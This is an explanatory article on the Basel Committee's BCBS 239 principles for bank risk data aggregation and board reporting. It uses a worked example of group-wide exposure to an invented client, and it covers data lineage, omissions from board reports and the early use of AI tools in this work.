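# The Basel Committee's principles for bank risk reporting to boards, and their use as a model for AI developers

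## What the 2008 crisis showed and what the Basel Committee asked for

The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) are 14 statements on how large banks should gather information about their risks and report it to the people who run them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a forum of central banks and bank supervisors with its secretariat in Basel, Switzerland. Bankers mostly call the document BCBS 239, after its number in the Committee's publication series. Eleven of the principles are for banks and three are for supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks and can order them to change. The first deadline for banks was January 2016, and ten years later the work was still unfinished, according to *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026). Directors of the companies that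 train the most capable AI models face the same underlying problem, since they also depend on their staff to tell them about dangers.

### What a bank's board can and cannot see

A large bank is usually a group in which a parent company owns many subsidiaries, each a separate legal entity with its own accounts and often its own national supervisor. A business line such as mortgages, corporate lending or trading may run through several subsidiaries in several countries. Some of the group's computer systems came from other banks it bought. A loan to a shipping company may be recorded in a system in Hamburg, while a derivative contract with the same company is recorded in London under a different spelling of its name.

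A bank's exposure is the amount it could lose if a borrower or trading partner (a "counterparty") defaults or a market moves against it. A concentration is a large exposure to one borrower, counterparty, industry or country. Banks set limits on their exposures, such as a maximum for any one borrower. These limits should follow from the bank's risk appetite, which is the level and type of risk it is able and willing to take given its business aims and its obligations to others. The Financial Stability Board's *Intensity and Effectiveness of SIFI Supervision* (2011) reports that supervisors considered such a framework effective only when the limits drive decisions, to the point of forcing a bank out of a business. ("SIFI" stands for systemically important financial institution.) A bank can enforce a group-wide limit only if it can add up exposures across the group. If its Hamburg and London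 offices each stay under the limit and nobody totals the two, the bank can exceed the limit without anyone knowing.

Banks divide the work of controlling risk into three lines of defence. The first line is the units that take the risks, such as lending departments and trading desks. The second is the functions that control those risks, mainly risk management and compliance. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two.

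The board of directors sits above all three, and many of its members come from outside the bank. The board approves the risk appetite and relies on reports to judge whether management is keeping to it. Directors can question a figure or ask the auditors for a second opinion, but they cannot check the positions in the trading system themselves. They may also have little contact with the business. Several banks told supervisors in 2009 that board members' past engagement with the firm did not match what people had come to expect of them.

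### What supervisors found after 2008

*Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), by the Senior Supervisors Group, is the fullest official account of how this arrangement performed in the crisis. The group's members were the authorities that oversaw major financial firms in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They interviewed 13 firms about funding at the end of 2008. Separately, they asked 20 global firms to grade their own risk management against recommendations that industry and official bodies had published that year, and followed up with interviews at 15 of those firms.

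Many of these firms could not total their exposures to other financial institutions within hours. One firm could do it for a single large counterparty within a day, but at times in autumn 2008 it needed the figure for a dozen or more counterparties that worried it. Two-thirds of the firms rated themselves only partly able to estimate, within hours, their concentrations by type of asset and their exposures to other institutions. Their actual abilities were, if anything, worse, because the supervisors judged the self-assessments too positive overall.

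One cause was that firms had grown by merger without integrating the systems they acquired. One firm ran two systems for the same business, and another left certain products and business lines out of its totals. Staff also compiled figures by hand. Some trades sat outside the main model for measuring exposure, and these made up a disproportionately large share of the counterparty exposure that firms did measure.

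The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers shows why a rough total of exposure was of little use. On 15 September 2008 the parent company, Lehman Brothers Holdings, filed for bankruptcy in the United States, and its London arm, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), entered administration, a British insolvency procedure. Two days later Barclays announced that it would buy the American broker-dealer, Lehman Brothers Inc. Anyone who had traded with "Lehman" now had claims on different companies with very different prospects. Hedge funds that had let the London arm reuse their securities to raise cash ranked as unsecured creditors and could not get at their positions. A bank needed to know its exposure to each Lehman company separately, and the Senior Supervisors Group found that firms struggled to aggregate exposures by legal entity.

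Boards were also poorly informed. Several senior managers admitted that the risks their firms had taken differed from the risks their directors believed the firms were taking. Supervisors rarely saw a firm give its board a robust measure of exposure along with the relevant limit, the capital the firm would need to hold after a loss of that size, and the steps management could take to restore its capital.

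The same supervisors saw the failure to manage liquidity as central to the crisis, so this evidence does not show that poor data was its main cause. Firms had bought assets they could not quickly sell, using loans that lenders could withdraw overnight. Besides fragmented systems, the supervisors listed boards that would not set an acceptable level of risk or keep to it, pay schemes that undermined control, and the higher standing of people who brought in revenue. Slow and incomplete totals made these faults harder to see.

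### From a recommendation to a published standard

The Basel Committee had already added guidance on management information systems in July 2009 and mentioned data aggregation in its corporate governance principles of October 2010. Neither document set a timetable for banks to put their data in order.

The push for one came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities and global standard setters. Its progress report of 4 November 2011 found that weak data systems were hampering stress tests and supervision at the largest firms, and warned that they would also hinder many international reforms, particularly the effort to make failing banks easier to wind up. Firms could produce sound reports more easily each quarter than each month, and more easily each month than each week, which suggested that people were patching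 the figures together. The report's first recommendation was that the FSB and the standard setters draw up expectations for data aggregation, which the largest banks would have to meet by the beginning of 2016, when they also had to begin holding extra capital to absorb losses.

The Basel Committee insisted on a deadline for two reasons. The FSB and the Senior Supervisors Group had both noted that earlier data projects at banks fell behind schedule for lack of money or management commitment. The Committee also worried that banks would let the work slide as memories of the crisis faded, because the costs come early and the benefits may take years to appear.

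The FSB report also gave a first outline of the principles, listing five tests that reports should meet: accuracy, integrity, completeness, timeliness and adaptability. The final text covers all five in Principles 3 to 6, with accuracy and integrity merged into one. The Basel Committee released a draft for comment, *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2012), on 26 June 2012 and published the final version on 9 January 2013.

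### Who has to comply, and under what law

The Principles are aimed first at global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would threaten the world financial system. The FSB names them in a list it updates every year. The first list, from November 2011, had 29 names, as the legal news site Mondaq reported in *Financial Stability Board Identifies 29 Global SIFIs and Announces Agreed Policy Measures*. Banks on the 2011 or 2012 list had until January 2016 to comply, and banks added later have three years from the date they join. The Committee "strongly suggested" that national supervisors also apply the Principles, on the same three-year terms, to banks that matter mainly to their home economy. It left supervisors free to extend them to smaller banks in proportion to their size and complexity.

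The Principles apply to the banking group as a whole and to its individual banks, to the main internal models for measuring risk, and to any risk data or reporting work that the bank has outsourced. The Committee allowed some flexibility on the 2016 deadline in exceptional cases, such as an outsourcing contract that ran beyond it.

Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no authority above that of states, and its decisions have no legal force. But its members undertake to apply its standards at home by the date it sets. The Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page on the website of KNF, the Polish financial supervisor. The legal study *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* treats the Committee as a leading source of informal law, whose texts countries outside its membership also adopt.

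The Charter separates standards, which members are expected to implement in full, from guidelines, which elaborate on those standards. BCBS 239 has features of both. Under its text, G-SIBs "must" meet the Principles by January 2016, but the Basel Committee lists it under "Guidelines" on its website. In February 2026, the Committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026) proposed moving the material, without changing policy, into a chapter headed "Risk data" in a single online collection. The Committee planned to finish the collection in the second half of that year.

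A bank therefore meets the Principles through its own country's rules. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks. An EU directive requires banks to have robust arrangements for identifying, managing, monitoring and reporting their risks, and each member state has written that duty into national law. If a bank cannot total its exposures, the ECB's legal case against it rests on that national law. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) explains how it applies these laws, with the Principles as its benchmark of best practice.

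### The 14 principles

Risk data aggregation means defining, gathering and processing risk data so that a bank can measure its risks against its risk appetite. It includes sorting, merging and breaking down data. The Principles have four parts. The first covers governance and computer systems, which the Committee treats as preconditions for the rest. The second covers gathering data, and the third covers the reports staff make from them, since a bank can have good data and still send its board an unusable report. The fourth is for supervisors.

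| Part | Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and infrastructure | 1. Governance | The bank puts risk data and risk reports under strong oversight from the top. |
| | 2. Data architecture and IT infrastructure | The bank builds systems that work in a crisis as well as in normal times. |
| Risk data aggregation | 3. Accuracy and integrity | The data are correct and reliable, and machines do most of the totalling. |
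| | 4. Completeness | The totals take in every material risk in the group, and staff can split them by entity, business line, industry or region. |
| | 5. Timeliness | Up-to-date totals are ready in time, soonest for risks that are critical or change fast. |
| | 6. Adaptability | The bank can answer unplanned requests, including those of its supervisor. |
| Risk reporting | 7. Accuracy | Reports match the underlying data, and staff check that they do. |
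| | 8. Comprehensiveness | Reports cover all material risk areas, in a depth that suits the bank and the reader. |
| | 9. Clarity and usefulness | Readers can understand the reports and make decisions from them. |
| | 10. Frequency | The board and senior managers decide how often reports come, and they come more often in a crisis. |
| | 11. Distribution | The right people get the reports, and confidential matter stays confidential. |
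| Supervision | 12. Review | Supervisors regularly examine how well a bank meets Principles 1 to 11. |
| | 13. Remedial actions and supervisory measures | Supervisors have and use the means to make a bank fix its weaknesses promptly. |
| | 14. Home/host cooperation | Supervisors in different countries work together on reviews and repairs. |

The principles contain almost no numbers. They do not specify how many hours a bank has to produce a report or how much error is acceptable. The FSB report had already said that precise standards would be hard to set because banks' business models differ so much. Each bank therefore writes its own requirements, and its supervisor judges whether they are good enough. This approach suits both trading houses and mortgage lenders, but it leaves plenty of room for argument over whether a given bank complies.

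The Committee expects a bank to meet all the principles for data and reports at once, so producing a report quickly does not excuse errors in it. It accepts trade-offs between principles only in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent request about a new kind of risk, and never when they would materially affect a decision about risk. When a bank does make a trade-off, the board and senior managers should know how the report falls short as a result.

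## How a bank turns scattered records into one risk figure

A banking group's total exposure to one client is one of the simplest figures in a risk report, but a bank can still get it badly wrong. Four of the 14 principles apply to how staff produce it: Principles 2 (data architecture), 3 (accuracy), 4 (completeness) and 6 (adaptability).

In an invented example, a bank limits its exposure to any one client to EUR 500m across the group. One client, Veldmark Chemicals, deals with three of the bank's subsidiaries, and each has typed the company's name differently.

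| Subsidiary | Client's name in the local system | Business with the client | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Veldmark Chemicals Ltd | Loan | EUR 320m |
| New York | Veldmark Chem. Limited | Credit line, not yet drawn | EUR 180m |
| Frankfurt | Feldmark Chemicals Ltd | Derivatives | EUR 140m |
| Whole group | | | EUR 640m |

No subsidiary sees a breach, because even London's loan is EUR 180m below the limit. The true total is EUR 640m, EUR 140m above the limit.

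### From the first entry to the group total

The three offices first have to agree on what "exposure" means. The Basel Committee treats a shared "dictionary" of terms as a precondition for accurate data. London's exposure is simply the money that Veldmark owes on its loan. New York has lent nothing yet, so its credit line does not appear on the balance sheet as a loan. Principle 4 still covers such off-balance-sheet exposures, because the client can draw the money later, and a company in trouble often does.

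The bank then has to decide how much of an unused credit line to count. The bank in the example counts unused lines in full, which brings the group total to EUR 640m. If it counted only a fifth, New York would contribute EUR 36m and the total would fall to EUR 496m, just inside the limit. The Committee does not require one measure for all risks, but it expects each system to make clear how it adds up exposures, so that the board and senior managers can judge the result.

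Next, the program has to recognise that the three records belong to the same client. If it groups records by name, it finds three companies. Principle 2 calls for single identifiers or uniform naming conventions across the group for legal entities, counterparties, customers and accounts. If all three records carry the same client code, the program finds one company. A bank can invent its own codes or use the Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for parties to financial transactions that public authorities and the industry were still building in 2013. But if the bank had dealt with three different Veldmark subsidiaries, each would rightly have its own code, and the bank would also need a record of which companies own which.

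Someone must first attach the code correctly. Each set of data has an owner on the business side, who must ensure that the front office (the staff who deal with clients) enters it correctly and keeps it up to date. An error here affects every total calculated from the data. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) describes the quality of source data as the commonly recognised root cause of good or poor results later in the process.

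The local systems then send their records to a group system, usually overnight, through automated transfers that bankers call feeds. Principle 3 calls for banks to automate most of this work. In one anonymised case study from supervisors in the Committee's 2023 report, a bank monitors every transfer between the systems that feed its measure of counterparty risk. The bank strictly enforces written agreements on what each system must deliver. It has also made these checks part of its risk governance, so the technology team does not run them in isolation.

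If the Frankfurt feed fails one night, the group report shows EUR 500m for Veldmark. That equals the limit, so a reader would conclude that the bank has not breached it but may lend Veldmark no more. Completeness by value, the share of the true amount that reached the report, is 500 divided by 640, or 78%. Staff can calculate this only by comparing the report with another source, such as the previous day's figure or Frankfurt's accounts.

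The Committee expects banks to measure how complete their risk data are and to explain the exceptions, but it sets no minimum percentage. A single percentage for the whole group would be of little use to the board anyway. If the bank has EUR 400bn of exposures and only the Veldmark contracts drop out of the Frankfurt feed, completeness across the group is still 99.97%, but the report omits a breach of EUR 140m. Counting missing items has a similar weakness. For the reports that banks file with their supervisor, the ECB's *Aggregated Data Quality Tables* (2026) give the share of expected data points that are missing and the share of failed validation rules, which are automatic tests such as checking that the parts add up to the total. A supervisor can apply these measures to every bank in the same way, but they give a missing billion the same weight as a missing million.

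A completeness check also misses a wrong name. If the Frankfurt feed arrives but nobody has linked "Feldmark" to Veldmark, every euro is in the group system and completeness is 100%. But the report shows EUR 500m for Veldmark and lists another EUR 140m under "Feldmark", a company that does not exist.

### Checking the total against the accounts

Principle 3 also calls for reconciliation, in which staff compare two records of the same thing and explain the differences. They usually compare risk data with the accounts, which auditors already examine. The Committee wants controls on risk data to be as robust as those on accounting data.

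Veldmark's accounting and risk records should not match exactly. London's loan is EUR 320m in both. New York's credit line is not among the loans in the accounts but should appear in the list of commitments. Frankfurt's accounts might record the derivatives at EUR 90m, the amount Veldmark would owe if the contracts ended today. The risk department's figure is EUR 140m because it adds EUR 50m for how much that debt could grow before the bank could close the contracts. Staff who know this can explain the gap. If the Frankfurt feed fails, staff will find the fault when they reconcile the records, because the EUR 90m in the accounts will have no matching entry in the risk data. They will find the wrong name only if they reconcile client by client, since Frankfurt's overall total is correct.

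Reconciliation also lets a bank keep more than one set of systems. The Committee prefers a single authoritative source for each type of risk, but it accepts several data models if robust automated processes reconcile them. One bank in the case studies built new central risk data systems and reconciles them daily with the systems that supply their data. It is moving its data across in stages and replacing manual controls with automated ones as the old systems close.

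The Committee accepts manual steps where the work needs professional judgement, and it allows spreadsheets if the bank has effective controls over them. For each manual workaround, the bank should document why it is appropriate, how much the accuracy of the total depends on it, and how the bank will reduce that dependence. The ECB also expects measures such as a second person checking the work and a log of every change and override, until the bank moves the step into a properly controlled system.

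At Veldmark's bank, the manual step might be one analyst using a spreadsheet to match the three spellings to one client code. This fails when someone in Frankfurt opens an account under a fourth spelling or when the analyst is away. The ECB reports large-scale miscalculations of important risk ratios and limits at banks it has reviewed, and attributes them to reconciliation errors, extensive manual adjustments, inconsistent or incomplete data, and weak controls.

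### Breaking the total down on demand

In a crisis, directors need more than a correct total because their questions change. If gas prices double, they may ask how much the bank has at stake with chemical companies in Germany. To answer, staff have to split the totals by industry and country, which Principles 4 and 6 expect them to be able to do on request. The Basel Committee gives the example of quickly totalling credit exposures on a given date for a list of countries, or for a list of industries across all business lines.

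This works only if the group system holds the individual records. If Frankfurt sends one subtotal for all its derivatives, headquarters can't identify the exposure to Veldmark or the chemical industry without asking Frankfurt to start again. One bank in the 2023 case studies used to collect mainly totals at group level. Recent crises made its managers realise that they needed figures for individual counterparties to be readily available.

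Several banks have responded by collecting individual transactions directly from their subsidiaries' systems. One of them first made an inventory of its reporting processes to find where data flowed and where they were held up. It then had to write a common data dictionary that worked for both the group and each subsidiary, and pay for technology that could handle the volume. The chief executive chaired monthly meetings on the project, and the bank can now total transaction-level data for the whole group. The case shows that a large bank can do this, but supervisors chose it as an illustration, and the Basel Committee gives no error rates from before and after the project.

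### Data lineage

Suppose the Veldmark total drops from EUR 640m to EUR 625m, although nobody has traded or repaid anything. To find the cause, someone has to trace the figure back through the bank's systems. Data lineage is the record of where a figure entered those systems, which ones it passed through, and what each one did to it. The ECB expects banks to keep this record at the level of data attributes, which often means single columns in a database table.

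For New York's credit line, the route might run like this:

1. A loan officer enters a credit line of USD 198m in one field. Another field holds the amount drawn so far, which is zero.
2. A program subtracts the amount drawn from the credit line and writes the result, USD 198m, in a third field.
3. Another program divides that by the exchange rate in a separate table. At 1.10 dollars to the euro the result is EUR 180m.
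4. The group system adds the EUR 180m to the figures from London and Frankfurt.

On Tuesday the program in step 3 used an old exchange rate of 1.20, and the credit line came out as EUR 165m. An analyst with the field-by-field record can find the error by checking a few fields. With a coarser record, which lists only the systems that feed the total, she could tell that something went wrong between New York and headquarters, but not which field was wrong.

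The ECB gives six uses for lineage, including tracing errors. A bank can also use it to judge whether its checks sit at the right points on the data's route, and to see how definitions in different parts of the bank depend on one another. It can confirm that a field still matches its definition after moving between systems, and find the right data for an unplanned request. Outside reviewers can use lineage to follow the route themselves.

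None of the 14 principles mentions lineage by name, but Principle 2 calls for adequate controls throughout the life of the data, and a bank can hardly show that it has them without knowing where the data go. The ECB said explicitly in its 2024 guide that it expects lineage, but only for the risk indicators that fall under a bank's data rules and the critical data behind them.

Banks still struggle with data lineage. WatersTechnology's *Banks hate data lineage, but regulators keep demanding it* reports on a 2025 benchmark study in which 10 banks ranked their progress over the past year in automating common data tasks. Regulatory reporting came first and lineage came last. Ten banks is a small sample, and a low rank may mean that the work is hard or that banks put it off. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026),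 a newsletter based on meetings with supervisors and banks, supports the first explanation. It describes lineage as a part of the standard that remains challenging, and lists the obstacles as old systems, scattered data, constant change, difficulty finding suitable software, and cost.

In old systems, the route from the original records to the risk figure is hard to trace because it is set out in program code, and the people who wrote the code may have left long ago. Staff then have to work out what each program does by studying the code or the data.

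Overlapping data stores add to the routes a figure can take into a report. One bank in the 2023 case studies had different data lakes (central stores of large volumes of data in their original form) across its group, legal entities, businesses and risk areas. Each had its own management, some of the data went unused, and some existed in several copies. When two copies of a figure disagree, staff have to trace the lineage to find out which one fed the report. The bank listed all its data lakes, sorted them by business need and use, and decided which ones it could shut down. Local rules in some countries, tight budgets and a shortage of experts held the work back, but the bank ended up with far fewer duplicates. Its managers won over local units by starting from what each business needed the data for.

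Spreadsheets can break the route from source to report. If an analyst pastes EUR 140m from one file into another, the new cell has no link to its source. Deloitte's *BCBS 239 Benchmark Survey 2026* (2026) covers more than 50 banks, mostly large ones based in the European Union. Most of them define lineage as running from the report back to the source system, though their progress varies. Many have neither systematic quality controls nor detailed lineage for the spreadsheets and other tools that staff build for themselves. Deloitte sells advice on these rules, so it gains when banks believe they have gaps. But the banks answered for themselves, which may understate the gaps, since banks in the 2022 assessment tended to see their own progress more favourably than their supervisors did.

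A merger brings in a second bank with its own client codes, definitions and undocumented systems. Under Principle 1, a buyer should assess the other bank's risk data before a material acquisition, and its board should consider the effect on the group's own data before deciding on the purchase. The buyer should also set a timetable for integrating the two banks' risk data. Even without a merger, a new product or software update can change the path from source records to the risk figure, so a lineage record goes out of date unless someone maintains it.

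This is why bankers dispute how much lineage they need. A complete map of every field would be expensive and never finished, but a bank that traces nothing has to work out where its figures came from in the middle of a crisis. Limiting the work to the data behind the main risk indicators, as the ECB does, seems a sensible compromise. For Veldmark, it would cover the loan amount, the credit line, the derivatives, the exchange rate and the client code, but not the client's telephone number. Bankers may then dispute which data count as critical, a choice the bank makes itself.

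### What banks may do when the data are imperfect

Suppose the Frankfurt feed is still down when a fire destroys Veldmark's main plant, and the head of risk wants the bank's exposure to Veldmark within the hour. The staff could report EUR 500m without mentioning that Frankfurt's data is missing, wait for the data, or estimate the missing amount.

Paragraph 22 of the Basel Committee's standard allows trade-offs between principles in exceptional circumstances. A bank needs policies for deciding when to make a trade-off, and should be able to explain how it affects decisions, in words and if possible in numbers. Here the staff would give up some completeness to gain speed. The fire makes the request urgent, but a broken feed in an ordinary client report is hardly exceptional. Sending EUR 500m without comment would fail the standard in any case, because the missing amount determines whether the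 bank is over its limit and so could change a decision.

Under paragraph 25, staff may apply expert judgement to incomplete data, but only by exception and only if this does not materially affect the bank's compliance with the Principles. For example, an analyst could take Frankfurt's last known figure of EUR 140m and add EUR 10m because markets have moved since. The report would then show about EUR 650m and note that EUR 150m of it is an estimate. The analyst has to document her method and criteria clearly enough for an independent reviewer to follow.

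The Committee does not say how many exceptions are too many. A bank that estimates the Frankfurt figure once a year is using expert judgement, but one that does so every week has failed to repair a broken feed. The supervisor has to decide the many cases in between, and can use a log of the bank's estimates to see how often it makes them.

Some banks have a formal process for such repairs. The bank that monitors its feeds corrects missing or wrong data through a dedicated application instead of emails and spreadsheets. Its staff report the number of manual adjustments to the committees that oversee the figures and refer serious cases to the chief risk officer.

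Other gaps last for years, as when a country's secrecy laws may stop a subsidiary from sending client data abroad. Senior managers should know which risks, subsidiaries or data a total leaves out, and the legal or technical reasons why. In its 2026 newsletter, the Basel Committee suggests that banks consider compensating controls, which means treating figures more cautiously where they know the data are weak. Veldmark's bank could, for instance, stop new lending to a client at EUR 450m until the Frankfurt feed is reliable. Similarly, the ECB says a bank should add a margin to its own estimate of the capital it needs where poor data might lead it to underestimate its risks.

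### What AI tools do for this work

Much of this work looks well suited to AI, since it consists of matching names, reading old code and spotting figures that seem wrong. The Basel Committee reported in 2023 that banks often said new technologies could write documentation, cut out manual steps, discover and display data flows, and keep lineage up to date. But it found that AI had not yet materially changed how banks aggregate their risk data. Among the early uses, one bank in the case studies used machine learning to find and monitor data errors while rebuilding its reporting to supervisors.

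In January 2026 the Committee still described the use of AI for risk data aggregation as being in its early stages, although AI had by then spread widely through the rest of banking. According to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (November 2026), more than 90% of the banks it supervises use AI tools and 85% use generative AI. These figures cover all uses, including fraud detection, credit assessment and customer service, so a bank counts even if its risk data staff don't use AI. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about banks' claims to have adopted AI, because there is no clear definition of adoption and no agreed way to measure its returns.

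The Committee advises fixing the source data before starting any digital project, and Deloitte likewise sees well-governed data as the foundation for generative AI. The Veldmark records show why. A matching tool would probably recognise "Veldmark Chem. Limited" as the London client. But "Feldmark Chemicals Ltd" could be a typing error or a different company, and the tool can't reliably distinguish the two unless Frankfurt recorded a registration number or an address. An error would lead the bank either to miss a real breach or to report one that never happened.

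This condition probably matters less for lineage. A tool that reads program code to trace where a figure came from needs access to the code and someone who can confirm the result, but it can work even where the data are poor. AI could therefore help most with the task that banks find hardest, although it cannot recover the source of a number that someone pasted into a spreadsheet by hand. The bank would still have to explain the tool's work, because the Basel Committee expects banks to document all their aggregation processes, automated or manual. If a model fills in the missing Frankfurt figure, the bank must be able to show how the model arrived at EUR 150m, just as it would for the analyst's estimate.

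## What a risk report to the board must contain, and how fast it must arrive

Once staff have the right total for Veldmark Chemicals, they still have to get it to someone who can act on it. Even with perfect data, a bank can fail by burying the figure on page 400 or sending it two months late. Principles 7 to 11 of the Basel Committee's standard cover the report itself, and Principle 5 covers how quickly the figures are ready.

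### What goes into the report

Under Principle 7, the figures in a report must match the data behind them. Staff reconcile the two and run automatic and manual checks for figures that look wrong. They keep a list of these checks that explains the arithmetic behind each one, and they record and explain errors in exceptions reports.

Some figures cannot be exact because they come from models or from stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in an imagined crisis. The Committee accepts approximations, but it expects the bank to decide how reliable they need to be. It also distinguishes accuracy from precision. A model that puts the possible growth in Veldmark's derivatives debt at EUR 50m, EUR 50m and EUR 51m on three runs is precise, but it is inaccurate if the right answer is EUR 80m. Senior managers set the requirements for both, which should be stricter for figures that more important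 decisions depend on.

Under Principle 8, the report should cover every significant type of risk: credit risk, market risk (losses when prices move), liquidity risk (running short of cash) and operational risk (failures of systems, people or processes). The Committee also lists capital, funding plans, stress test results and projections of the bank's capital and liquidity ratios. The report should compare exposures with the bank's limits, assess future risks, recommend action where appropriate, and give the status of measures that the board or senior managers have already agreed.

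For Veldmark, whose invented bank has EUR 640m at stake against a limit of EUR 500m, the entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What directors read |
|---|---|
| Reconciled figure (Principle 7) | Exposure is EUR 640m. The accounts and the list of commitments support EUR 590m of this. The other EUR 50m allows for growth in the derivatives debt. |
| Exception (Principle 7) | The Frankfurt feed failed on two nights this month. Staff have since filled the gap. |
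| Limit (Principle 8) | The limit is EUR 500m, so the bank is EUR 140m over it. |
| Forecast (Principle 8) | If gas prices rise by a fifth, the derivatives exposure will grow by EUR 30m and the total will reach EUR 670m. |
| Recommendation (Principle 8) | Cancel New York's unused credit line of EUR 180m, as the contract allows. The total will fall to EUR 460m, or EUR 490m if gas prices rise. |
| Earlier decisions (Principle 8) | In March the board ordered a single client code. London and New York now use it, and Frankfurt will from June. |

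Without the forecast, directors might cancel only EUR 140m of the credit line, which would bring the total down to exactly EUR 500m. The bank would then breach the limit again as soon as gas prices rose.

Forecasts tend to be too optimistic. In *Bank expectations and prudential outcomes*, a Bank of England working paper, Suss and Hughes used forecasts that banks had filed with their regulators. Banks tended to expect higher returns, higher capital ratios and fewer bad loans than they went on to have, although some forecast much more accurately than others. A board could allow for this optimism if each report showed last year's forecast next to the actual result. The Principles do not explicitly require that comparison.

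Comparing exposures with limits is also harder for some risks than for others. The best evidence comes from the *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* (2019) by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies. ASIC reviewed seven large Australian financial firms, including the four biggest banks. It used its legal powers to obtain more than 29,000 documents and interviewed 60 directors and executives. The review focused on the risk that a firm breaks laws or rules, as one example of the risks that do not come from lending or trading.

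One firm had 88 measures for its financial risks and 14 for its non-financial ones. Only two of the seven firms had measures that could warn directors when the firm was nearing its limit for breaking rules. At another firm, the chief risk officer's reports on the risk of breaking rules used different measures from the board-approved risk appetite, so directors could not tell whether the firm was within it.

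Even a clear report of a breach did not always lead to action. At one firm, two of the three non-financial risks stayed outside the board's risk appetite for 24 months, while all three financial risks stayed inside. ASIC found no clear evidence in the minutes that directors had pressed for an urgent return to the limits. This is a good reason to include the row on earlier decisions, which shows directors each month whether anyone has done what they asked.

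### Numbers and explanation

Under Principle 9, reports should be clear and concise, yet comprehensive enough for an informed decision. They should balance figures with explanation, with proportionally more explanation for readers higher up the bank. A credit officer in London needs a list of Veldmark's contracts and can work out the rest. A director sees only one total for the client, so someone has to explain that three offices each dealt with Veldmark without knowing that the others did too.

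The more a report relies on interpretation, the more directors depend on the judgement of the managers they oversee, who write the explanations and may also have approved the lending. The Committee sets no ratio of figures to words and leaves the board to decide whether the balance is right.

### When staff may leave something out

The Committee has a materiality test for leaving information out of reports, but its wording in paragraph 23 is muddled. The main clause allows omissions only exceptionally, and only if they do not affect decisions at the bank. The text in brackets, which should explain this, describes the opposite case, in which the missing information would have influenced the directors or led them to a different judgement. It makes sense only as a description of what staff must not leave out. Paragraph 56 supports that reading, because it treats an omission as material if it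 could influence a reader's decisions about risk.

The size of an omission does not settle whether it is material. Suppose the monthly report of Veldmark's bank leaves out two items:

- **Home loans.** The report omits 6,000 mortgages worth EUR 900m in total. The bank has EUR 120bn of mortgages and a limit of EUR 140bn. The report shows EUR 119.1bn, and no director would act differently on the true figure.
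- **A shipping loan.** The report omits a loan of EUR 15m to Carrow Shipping. The bank's other exposure to Carrow is EUR 490m, and its limit for one client is EUR 500m. The true total is EUR 505m, so the report hides a breach.

The omitted shipping loan is 60 times smaller than the omitted mortgages, but it is the material omission. No threshold in euros gets both cases right, because any threshold low enough to catch the loan also catches the mortgages. Comparing each omission with the room left under its limit works better. The mortgages would use up 4.5% of the room under their limit, and the shipping loan 150% of the room under its own.

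That rule fails where the bank has no limit yet, or where the amount is a poor guide to the danger. A new product with only EUR 20m at stake will have EUR 320m at stake within a year if the amount doubles every quarter. If a clerk sends EUR 2m to the wrong account and the bank gets it back, the bank loses nothing, but the same faulty control may apply to every payment it makes. The Committee therefore tells banks to consider the type of risk, how the business is changing, and how the missing information might affect later decisions.

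The test is hard to apply honestly because the people who write the report have to predict what directors would do with information that directors have not seen. They may also have reasons to withhold it, such as a breach that happened while they were in charge. As its main safeguard, the Committee requires the bank to be able to explain its omissions to its supervisor. The Committee also gives the board some responsibility for knowing what is missing from the report.

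### What the board itself has to do

Under paragraph 31, the board decides what it needs from risk reports and should be aware of anything that prevents them from fully totalling the bank's risks. Directors should make sure they ask for and receive the information they need to oversee the bank (paragraph 64). They should tell senior managers when the reports fall short, and whether the reports have the right amount of detail and the right mix of figures and explanation (paragraph 65). The bank should periodically confirm with recipients that the reports are still relevant. Some banks do this by regularly surveying the people who use the data, according to the Basel Committee's 2023 review.

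The ECB similarly expects members of the management body to confirm regularly that the reports are meaningful, balanced and useful for making decisions. In EU law, the management body includes top executives as well as outside directors.

A review by the US Federal Reserve, described in the Federal Register (2017), found that the quantity and complexity of information can overwhelm the boards of large financial institutions. It called boards "inherently disadvantaged" because they depend on senior managers for the quality and availability of their information. In 2021 the Federal Reserve issued guidance that sets out five attributes of an effective board, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021). One is that the board directs senior managers to supply information with enough scope, detail and analysis for sound decisions. Like the Basel Committee, the Federal Reserve chose general principles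 over standard requirements.

Directors who define their own reports cannot request a figure about a danger they have never heard of. They can partly solve this problem by asking for categories of information. A board could ask for every limit the bank has broken or nearly broken, every large estimate, and every risk that managers discussed among themselves and then left out of the report. Directors can make such a request without knowing the risks in advance, though they still rely on managers to answer it fully.

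In practice, many boards ask for less than they could. Directors told ASIC that they found it hard to oversee non-financial risks in such large firms, but ASIC saw no strong trend of directors seeking better data in response. At two firms, some directors could not explain the measures attached to their own limits, or understood them inconsistently. *Information overload* (2019), a study of British financial firms by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, suggests one reason boards don't ask for more. Some board chairs told its interviewers that asking for better papers could be futile, because after several rejected drafts the deadline arrives and the board has to take what there is.

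Boards that persist can get better reports, however. At one Australian firm, the compliance report used to contain the key information but not highlight it. After a conscious effort by the board, the report listed risks from most to least severe, with commentary on each. At another firm, the chief risk officer's report mostly covered the risks rated green first, so directors reached the broken limits last.

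Someone also has to enforce what the board asks for. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), guidance for the staff who organise board meetings, describes some staff who can reject a poor paper, whoever wrote it, and others who only collect papers. One of those who only collect papers said that the executive responsible for each paper was supposed to check its content but generally did not have time.

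### How long board papers are

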